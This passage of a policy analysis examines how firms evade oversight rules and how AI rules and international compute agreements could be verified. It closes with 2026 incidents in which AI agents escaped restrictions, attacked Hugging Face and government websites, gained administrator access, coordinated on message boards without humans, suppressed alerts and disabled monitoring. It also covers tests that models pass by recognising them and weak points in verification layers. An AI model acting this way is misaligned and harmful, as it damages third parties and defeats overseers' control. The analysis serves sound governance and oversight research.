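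Three financial trade bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, dispute this evidence in their *Consultation response*. They argue that clients trade less at year-end anyway, and that banks regularly cancel offsetting derivatives for good reasons. They also object that the statistical model explains little of the variation between banks, and that a bank would have to cut its total exposures by an unrealistic €51 billion to lower its score by one point. Their doubts about repos are reasonable. Their objections are less persuasive for derivatives, because a general slowdown would affect banks in the middle of a band as much as those near the edge. A model can also leave most of the variation unexplained and still show that one group changed its behaviour when the rule arrived.

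### Routes around AI rules

A developer might keep a model just below the training computation threshold at which SB 53 and the RAISE Act begin to apply. Splitting training into stages would help little, since SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. But it does not count the computation a finished model uses to work through a problem, which can also make the model more capable. No public evidence shows a developer staying below the threshold to avoid the law, though such a choice would be hard to recognise because companies have good commercial reasons to use less computation.

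Other fields provide better evidence that companies respond to thresholds. The banks near the edge of a band are one example. In Spain, Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez's *Under the Radar* found that an unusually large number of firms declared revenue just below €6 million, above which the tax authority monitors them more closely.

The leading AI developers earn far more than $500 million, the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. The gap is more likely to matter for a company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. Even without planning to avoid these duties, it could train a very capable model, use it only for its own research, and owe the state neither a safety framework nor the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

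Internal use is also the most important route for large developers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced models exist first inside the companies that build them. They expect developers to keep some models private for longer, because a model that automates AI research may be worth more kept secret than sold. Under SB 53, such a model would appear only in the company's confidential summaries.

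Developers' use of unreleased models is well documented, but it is less clear whether they examine those models less carefully than the ones they sell. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence either way. METR's work inside Anthropic has since given outsiders some view of that one company. There is still no evidence that any developer has kept a model private to escape a rule.

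A developer can also avoid a reporting duty by deciding that an event doesn't meet the definition of an incident. The developer is the first to judge whether a model's deception meets SB 53's conditions for a report, and is often the only one with the facts. There is no confirmed public case of a developer misclassifying an incident to avoid reporting it. New York City's hiring law and OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project both show how hard it is for outsiders to contest such judgments, but neither proves evasion.

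Companies sometimes move production when one country tightens its rules. Rema Hanna found, in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), that tighter American air pollution law led the affected multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5 per cent and their foreign output by about 9 per cent. In AI, the nearest evidence concerns where companies sell. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some new models from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there. The decision shows that regulation can affect where developers operate, although openly staying out of a market is not evasion.

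Moving abroad is less useful when a rule depends on where a product is sold. The EU's duties apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, so a developer can escape them only by giving up its European customers. But a developer loses no customers by moving a model it uses only internally, so it could combine two of these routes by running its most dangerous work privately in a country with few rules. This concern is only a prediction, and the need for specialist staff and large data centres limits how easily a developer could relocate.

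### Limiting displacement

One remedy is to check totals that must add up. But Ecuador's tax authority could verify only part of a firm's revenue, and not the costs the firm subtracted from it. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a government in this position might allow deductions only for costs it can easily verify. But honest firms would then pay tax on real expenses they couldn't deduct.

For AI, the obvious total to check is computing power. Suppose records from cloud providers show that a developer used 100 units in a year, and its reports account for 60. If a training run large enough to fall under the law takes 20 units, the unexplained 40 could contain two unreported runs. The regulator could rule out a hidden run only if the unexplained amount were below 20. Proposals to account for AI chips internationally rest on similar reasoning. Checking computing totals would require meters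 and inspectors, and could reveal commercial plans. Its main weakness is that it measures how much computing a company used but not what the computing was for. A developer could therefore cover an unreported run with a large entry for "other research", much as firms in Ecuador used "Other Administrative Costs".

Another remedy is to check at unpredictable times, or all the time. If a company breaks a rule on ten days and an inspector visits on a randomly chosen sixth of all days, the company has about a 16 per cent chance of escaping every visit, whereas it can escape them all if it knows the dates. But random visits cost more to staff, and Zou doubts that local officials would keep the schedule secret from polluters. More frequent checks don't depend on secrecy. At sites monitored every third day, he found a statistically insignificant gap of less than 0.3 per cent. Daily monitoring cost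 about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

Bank regulators can achieve something similar by using averages. The table shows how much a bank lowers its reported figure by halving an exposure for one day at a time.

| Figure that regulators use | Bank cuts on the last day of the year | Bank cuts on the last day of each quarter | Bank cuts on the last day of each month |
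|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 4.2% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Average of all days | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The trade bodies oppose daily and monthly averages because banks would need expensive new systems and would have less time to check each figure. They propose averaging four quarter-ends instead. As the table shows, this would catch a bank that cuts back once a year but not one that does so every quarter. Naylor and colleagues cite some evidence that daily averages work, from research on the leverage limit. EU banks could use quarter-end figures for that limit, while banks in some other places had to use daily averages. The EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-ends significantly more than the others did.

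Regulators have been slow to change the rule for the largest banks. The Basel Committee, which sets it, consulted on using averages in 2024 but still used year-end data for its 2025 assessment. In 2026, the US Federal Reserve proposed using average values for some indicators.

An AI developer often knows when an evaluator is coming, because it has to set up accounts and prepare a version of the model. Evaluators with permanent access, like METR's staff at Anthropic, could decide when to test. The main objection is security, since people with permanent access can also see trade secrets at any time.

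Overseers can also measure outcomes instead of compliance. The satellite recorded air quality whether or not a monitor was running, much as the road tests recorded what Volkswagen's cars emitted outside the laboratory. For AI, regulators could sample how models behave in ordinary use, or collect reports of harm from victims and customers. A company can't improve these figures by moving its evasion to another document. One drawback is the loss of privacy, because the records contain other people's conversations. Another is that the outcomes that matter most are too rare to measure. A company whose models carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year would have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years. Regulators could count near misses instead, but they would have to define a near miss, and a company could try to influence the definition.

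The most direct answer to the problem of internal models is to extend developers' duties to cover them. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test for hidden, misaligned goals before they use a model internally, limit who may use it and for what, set up a board to oversee such use, and share the essential information with selected government agencies. They reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts on AI and found that in most, "deploy" could already cover more than public release. If courts accepted that broader reading, governments might be able to apply some existing rules to internal use without a new law.

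The main drawback for developers would be delay. They change internal models often, and a full assessment before each use could slow the research that makes those models valuable. A duty that applied only when a model gained important new abilities or permissions would cause less delay, but the developer would probably decide when that had happened.

The main objection to starting duties earlier is that some activity will still come before them. If duties begin when staff start to use a model, a company can describe that use as testing. If they begin with testing, the danger may arise in training, as OpenAI acknowledged when it asked California to require monitoring at both stages. Each earlier start shortens the period in which nobody is checking, but the new duty helps only if someone other than the developer can tell when it starts.

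## Six verification layers proposed for international AI agreements

A developer that moved its most dangerous internal work to a country with few rules would escape every American state law. An agreement between governments could prevent this, but governments will hesitate to restrain their own AI industries unless they can check that rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks that could eventually let them do so. The working paper draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. RAND, a US research organisation, released it in July 2025 without formal peer review, to invite comments.

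Baker and colleagues designed these layers to back each other up, whereas American legislators have added theirs one law at a time. The proposal also must withstand a stronger opponent, because a government that wants to break an agreement can order chip makers, data centre owners and developers on its territory to help hide the violation.

### The four subgoals

Under the proposal, organisations confidentially declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. The checks cover only large-scale work, which means roughly the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Inspectors then have to establish four facts:

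- **1A:** Organisations produced their declared models and outputs in the way they claim.
- **1B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test.
- **2A:** Known data centres do no large-scale work that their owners have not declared.
- **2B:** Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over several places.

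If all four are true, no large violation is possible. Anyone who breaks the agreement uses chips either openly or secretly. Open use is a violation if the declaration is false (1A), or if it is true but describes forbidden work (1B). Secret use happens either in a known data centre (2A) or in a hidden one (2B).

Baker and colleagues put the chance of catching a violation at roughly the chance for the weakest subgoal, because a government can choose which subgoal to evade. The exception is when a government cheats a little on several subgoals. If the agreement covers anything above 4,000 chips, a government could keep 3,000 undeclared chips in a known data centre and 3,000 in a hidden one. Together they violate the agreement, although neither group exceeds the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest using a lower limit for each subgoal, such as half the overall one.

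The proposal doesn't cover small projects, so it satisfies the premise about easier routes only for large ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be dangerous without running on thousands of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI research requires relatively few chips and is harder to detect than the activities that past arms treaties restricted.

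### What each layer observes

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that covers all four subgoals, so a complete layer could verify an agreement on its own. Any of the six layers can fail if a government corrupts the records, causes instruments to give false readings, or keeps its staff silent.

The first layer uses *security features in the AI chips*. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then make the chip sign a certificate showing what code and data it used to produce a model. Confidential Computing could let inspectors test a model without seeing its contents, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified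 Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Network taps* are separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared work. Manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment next to the chips for the taps to see all of this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead outlines a gateway at the edge of the data centre. The gateway would store a timed *hash* (a short code that changes if the data change) of everything that enters or leaves. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches the hashes. The design addresses 1A and 2A but not 1B, and is still only a schematic.

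The third layer uses *analog sensors* to measure signals such as power and temperature. Inspectors use these measurements to estimate how much computing the chips did, and compare that estimate with the declared total. They also rerun random parts of the declared work on chips they trust. A developer that labeled a hidden training run "other research" would risk being caught, because inspectors might pick that item to rerun.

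Measurement error limits what sensors can find. If they misjudge the amount of computing by 5 per cent in a country that runs a million chips, the work of 50,000 chips could go unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Researchers have begun to fill this gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by NVIDIA chips, including recordings of training hidden among declared work for customers.

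The other three layers rely mainly on people. In the proposed *whistleblower programme*, relevant employees would regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors. They would all stay for the same length of time, so their employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees would also read the parts of their employer's declaration about their work. Someone who knows nothing of a violation might still notice, for instance, that the declaration assigns their team to a project it never worked on.

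*Staff interviews* can catch people who don't want to disclose anything but give inconsistent answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. The last layer, *national intelligence*, covers informants, intercepted messages and cyber operations. It can work without the other side's cooperation. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means, such as satellites.

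The table shows how each layer would address each subgoal. In the last three rows it lists people who might know of a violation.

| Layer | 1A: produced as claimed | 1B: required properties | 2A: known sites accounted for | 2B: no hidden sites | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed certificates | Confidential tests on the operator's chips | Certificates for all of a chip's work | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Partly, but probably not secure enough |
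| Network taps | Traffic matches declared work | Tests on trusted chips | No unexplained traffic | Tracking chips from factory to destruction | No |
| Analog sensors | Reruns of declared work | Tests on trusted chips | Power use matches declared total | Servers that refuse forbidden work | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | AI engineers, officials | AI engineers, officials | Also data centre managers | Also builders and suppliers | Yes |
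| Staff interviews | The same people | The same people | The same people | The same people | Yes |
| National intelligence | The same people, plus intercepted data | The same people, plus intercepted data | The same people, plus intercepted data | The same people, plus intercepted data | Yes, for states with strong agencies |

Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three layers that rely on people is unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that whistleblowers and interviews will probably be critical if governments need verification soon, because they require no new technology.

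### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". The layers collect different kinds of evidence, so they are more diverse than California's two documents, which are both written by the same company. But many of the table's 24 full cells depend on the same hardware, permission or people.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips. A government that does not trust the supply chain therefore has reason to doubt the certificates from every AI chip. Taps and sensors can avoid this problem because they are simpler devices, which inspectors can have made by suppliers they trust. But to rerun declared work or test a model, inspectors may need the same type of AI chip as the operator, and a hidden flaw in that type could mislead inspectors in the first three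 layers at once. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on a different type of chip and checking that the results agree.

The two off-chip layers also use the same method for 1B, tests on trusted chips. They count as two checks only if they use different tests and equipment. Even then, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both, and the test on the operator's own chips too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes a related scheme that combines monitoring hardware in data centres with a special data centre that both sides have verified. A fault in that shared facility could likewise affect every analysis done there.

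Most of the layers also depend on site access. Inspectors need a government's cooperation to install taps and sensors, check chips for tampering, interview staff and receive visits from employees. If the government expels them, five layers stop or become much weaker, and only national intelligence continues much as before. An expulsion would be obvious, and Baker and colleagues say other governments could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. A government that delays visits or restricts what inspectors see may do more damage, because the layers would still appear to work.

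The last three layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence) all work less well when a project's staff are loyal to their government. If a government uses only people it has vetted and watches closely for a secret project, they may neither volunteer information nor reveal it in an interview, and foreign agencies will find it hard to recruit them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are therefore closer to one layer than two. Intelligence is more independent, because intercepted messages can expose a project even if everyone on it is loyal.

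Keeping a project small is difficult today. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for a version of Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many builders and suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that whistleblowers will come forward, since governments would probably sign such an agreement only amid widespread concern about AI. Whistleblowing is a less reliable safeguard in a country that punishes dissent severely. Baker and colleagues also recognise that fewer people will have to know about a project if AI takes over more of the research.

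Dependence between layers can also help inspectors. To defeat the chips' security, a government would need hardware specialists, technicians and perhaps factory staff, any of whom might reveal the effort. Baker and colleagues argue that the layers that rely on people therefore make the technical layers less likely to fail, as well as backing them up. This works only if the additional people are less loyal than the original team.

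### The search for hidden data centres

For 2B, the table makes the technical layers look stronger than they would be when an agreement begins. Chips and servers can block forbidden work only if someone has built a lock into them, and tracking chips from the factory cannot show where earlier chips went. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the chip locks would first require inspectors to find the chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, probably by non-technical means and satellite images. The early search for hidden chips would therefore rely largely on people, supplemented by satellites and sales records.

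Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for AI agreements, including RAND's, and concluded that this search is the part most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They measured data centres by their equivalent in H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one open analysis of satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

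Baker and colleagues define large-scale work as using thousands of chips or more, so satellites may miss the smallest sites the agreement would cover. They suggest governments could choose a much higher threshold, such as hundreds of thousands of chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government actively conceals a site, inspectors cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

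The estimate of what satellites can see comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Those older chips would matter less as they wore out, but more if better algorithms let developers do more with each one.

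### What Iraq showed about declared sites

Nuclear inspectors have already had to deal with hidden sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings outside the routine inspections, and some at sites Iraq had never declared.

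More frequent checks of the declared material would have missed Iraq's programme too. The IAEA distinguishes between declarations that are *correct* and those that are *complete*, and its routine inspections in Iraq had mainly tested whether declarations were correct. Baker and colleagues started from this distinction in drawing up their subgoals. They also divide 2B into hidden clusters inside known data centres and hidden clusters elsewhere, and Iraq had the nuclear equivalent of both.

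In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model *Additional Protocol* that gives inspectors broader rights. A country that adopts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, nuclear fuel cycle research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may contain traces of secret enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force. But the protocol is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can decline it.

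The IAEA also now plans inspections by listing every technically plausible path by which a country could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, building a secret one or importing what it needs. Its analysts break each path into steps and choose checks that could detect some of them, giving priority to the paths the country could complete fastest. Russia objected in the early 2010s that this left too much to the inspectors' judgment, but it lets analysts find paths that no check covers before a country uses them.

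A similar analysis for AI would show why old chips matter. Suppose a government planning a secret training run has to obtain chips, prepare a site with enough power, and staff it. If inspectors have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each step, they have a 66 per cent chance of detecting the project (1 − 0.7³). If the government already has unrecorded chips, only two steps remain and the chance falls to 51 per cent. Better sensors in known data centres would not change either figure.

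AI inspectors also have less physical evidence than nuclear inspectors. Particles of enriched uranium can stay in a building for years, but the main product of a training run is a file that somebody can copy and move. Inspectors therefore have to detect the run while it is happening or rely on records and people afterwards.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes worldwide controls on AI computing, cites the IAEA's overlapping methods as a model and North Korea and Iran as cases where they worked. The cross-check worked well in North Korea in 1992, when samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspect sites, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In Iran, an exiled opposition group publicly named the secret enrichment site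 at Natanz in August 2002, months before inspectors first visited it. The two cases support the claim that separate sources can expose a false declaration, but they are much weaker evidence that exposure will stop a determined government.

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to violations, including sanctions, export controls and even cyber or military attacks, but they do not try to solve enforcement. All of these responses also harm the countries that use them, so a violator might reasonably doubt that any would be carried out.

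### Ambiguous findings

Inspectors have to work out what caused an alarm before anyone imposes a sanction. An unexpected rise in power use may come from a secret training run or a faulty cooling system. More layers produce more false alarms as well as more true ones.

Suppose one of 100 data centres is violating the agreement. Suppose also that each of six independent layers has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the violation and a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm at a compliant site.

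| Inspectors act on | Chance of catching the cheat | Honest sites they suspect, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 98% | 11.3 |
| Alarms from at least two layers | 89% | 0.6 |

If inspectors acted on any single alarm, they would suspect about 11 honest sites for each cheating site. Requiring a second alarm removes nearly all of these errors and lowers the chance of detection by only nine percentage points. But this improvement depends on the alarms being independent. If one faulty power supply can disturb both the taps and the sensors, the second alarm may add little evidence. The real false-alarm rates are also unknown. Ansari found no published study that measured them for detecting AI training from power use.

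Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. They could then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by interviewing more of its staff or rerunning more of its work. If doubts remained, they could ask to see more confidential information than usual. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the country's AI clusters shut down during the investigation. The IAEA also sometimes responds to an unclear result by recounting all the nuclear material at a plant, which is slow and expensive.

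The last option is a partial penalty, or one imposed with some probability, for violations that inspectors cannot prove. Without it, a government could break the rules in many small ways that each had an innocent explanation. But honest governments would sometimes be penalized too, which could make them less willing to join.

### Agreements before the technology is ready

The technical layers will not be ready soon. Engineers still have to design secure chip features, suitable taps and sensors, and tamper-proof server enclosures, and find reliable ways to tell from the data whether a cluster ran only its declared work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of those solutions have not been built or tested against attacks. They want pilot projects first, then attempts by leading experts to break the systems, then mass production. If each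 AI chip needed its own sensor, manufacturers would have to make and install millions of sensors.

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and concluded that the ones a treaty needs most, such as a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide enough deployment another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, chips may be harder to track from the factory if more companies can make them. Ansari also argues that the hardware need only reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because it is unrealistic to expect hardware that a government cannot tamper with.

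According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would concentrate AI chips in monitored data centres and have operators switch off any that inspectors could not check adequately, rather than wait for better hardware. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can work out what it is computing. The major drawback is that this would also stop harmless work. The less inspectors can verify, the stricter the rule for everyone has to be. The shutdowns would also not cover chips that inspectors had failed to find.

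## Which layers caught the AI agent incidents of 2026

Most of those international checks have not been put into practice. The checks that already apply to American developers faced an unplanned test in 2026, when AI agents from several companies entered other organisations' systems without permission. An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other software.

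The best documented case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it told the public on 21 July.

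| Case | When the agents acted | Who noticed first | Who told the public or a government | Delay | Consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Apparently Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days to the first report, 8 days until OpenAI named its agents | State investigation, subpoena and lawsuit |
| OpenAI's agents on Australian government websites | June | OpenAI or a third party | California describes the case in its complaint | Probably at least two weeks before anyone identified it | Part of the same lawsuit |
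| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by its own account | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to four months | State inquiry |
| Meta's systems | By early August | Meta, by its own account | Meta, days after OpenAI | Unclear | No known sanction |
| More than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests, including Hugging Face | Various dates | Mostly unclear | OpenAI told California's attorney general, who announced the number on 16 November | Varies | Part of the same lawsuit |

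The Hugging Face case is the only one in which the first public report clearly came from the victim. Anthropic and Meta both say they found their own cases, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Both came forward within days of OpenAI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Anthropic's tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led its rivals to search their own records. If so, OpenAI's disclosure exposed gaps at two other companies, although no law required them to look.

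### What the incidents can test

The incidents are much better evidence about detection and delay than about how the layers would perform against a company determined to deceive. As far as anyone knows, no manager told an agent to attack an outsider, and a company has its own reasons to find agents that have escaped its control. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The layers would probably do worse against deliberate evasion, because a company that had planned it would have no such reason to investigate and could delete the evidence.

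The table also leaves out every incident that nobody noticed. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate counts, and a regulator could do the same with incidents. OpenAI's list has 80 incidents, according to the record. Suppose outside researchers, working independently, found ten incidents, eight of which were on that list. OpenAI would then seem to find about eight in ten incidents, so the true total would be about 100, with about 18 unknown to both. If OpenAI and the researchers tended to notice the same conspicuous cases, the true total would be higher. A real estimate would need details of every incident on OpenAI's list, which California says the company has not supplied.

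### Where the time went

OpenAI took seven days after the attack ended to discover that its agents were responsible, and one more day to announce it. That would have met even the 48-hour deadline for incident reports that Governor Newsom's recommendations would set. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident.

A longer delay came before the attack. Constantin writes that the agents had been escaping their restrictions for months before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the models had collaborated through message boards without humans, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape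 while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so only someone watching at the time could have limited the damage. SB 53 relies on documents and reports that developers write themselves, usually after the event. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, which would address this delay. The proposed duty concerns third parties' security, so it would cover the Hugging Face attack but might not cover an agent that takes over the developer's own systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security against such takeovers. Constantin reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to it.

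Monitoring can also fail. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. According to the complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can switch off a monitor can make several layers of oversight fail at once, because the same event may be missing from the developer's logs, the evaluators' transcripts and whatever the state later receives.

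### Why SB 53 did not apply

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico, as cited by Constantin. There was probably no duty to report it, because a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either at Hugging Face.

SB 53 also covers some deception of developers, except in tests designed to elicit it. The July agents were in a test of hacking, not deception, so it is arguable whether that exception applied. The agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI seem closer to the definition because the company was already using them. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether these agents had increased catastrophic risk enough to count. Incident reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders would not normally learn whether OpenAI had filed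 one.

The definition therefore leaves out some of the most useful warnings. An agent that attacks a software company and hurts nobody may reveal the same failure of control as one that later attacks a hospital. A duty to report near misses would have covered the first case, but officials would also have had to sort through more reports of minor events.

### The investigation and subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to rely on broader powers, and had opened a formal investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". It adds that he already had a binding agreement with OpenAI, signed in 2025 when he cleared the company's restructuring. This additional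 layer required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, but it did not prevent the July attack.

At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that can come before a lawsuit. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models. Bonta's office was also examining Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

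The state's complaint, as quoted by Johnson, alleges that OpenAI supplied only "a smattering of publicly available information", its own self-serving blog posts and several dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state says the messages described only selected incidents, and only at a high level, and that the company withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about. Lecher (2026) reports in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that Bonta said at a press conference that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

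Still, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The count does not show how serious each case was.

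Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation or was still gathering material. Only about seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and companies often hand over documents in stages. Some redactions may protect the organisations that the agents entered. But a company that can count its losses of control presumably has some record of each one, and could have supplied at least a short description.

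A lawsuit may get the state more information, because the state can then demand documents from the other side and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports.

### The lawsuit of 16 November

California Attorney General Bonta announced a suit alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, makes two claims.

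The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed its agents to enter third parties' software repositories, websites and government databases without permission. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TheWrap describes an allegation about foreign government databases with sensitive health information, which probably concerns the same case.

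The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state believes the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the testing's value to society.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff use a breach of another statute as evidence of an unlawful practice, so the state could use SB 53 that way, but this argument does not appear in press accounts of the complaint. The requested penalties of $2,500 for each defendant and each violation also come from the Unfair Competition Law.

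California named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 placeholders for parties it may identify later. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each named defendant, the penalty at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about four minutes. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face instead would bring the penalty to $3.5 million. Counting a separate violation for every person who saw a misleading statement could raise it much further.

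The other remedies could therefore matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits gained through the alleged misconduct and return money or property it acquired through unfair competition. It also seeks an order requiring OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget. Such an order would add a layer of oversight that the legislature has not enacted, but only for OpenAI.

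No court is known to have ruled on the allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, six days after the filing, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and disregarded red flags.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled the company out for an industry-wide problem. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models had done, and that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

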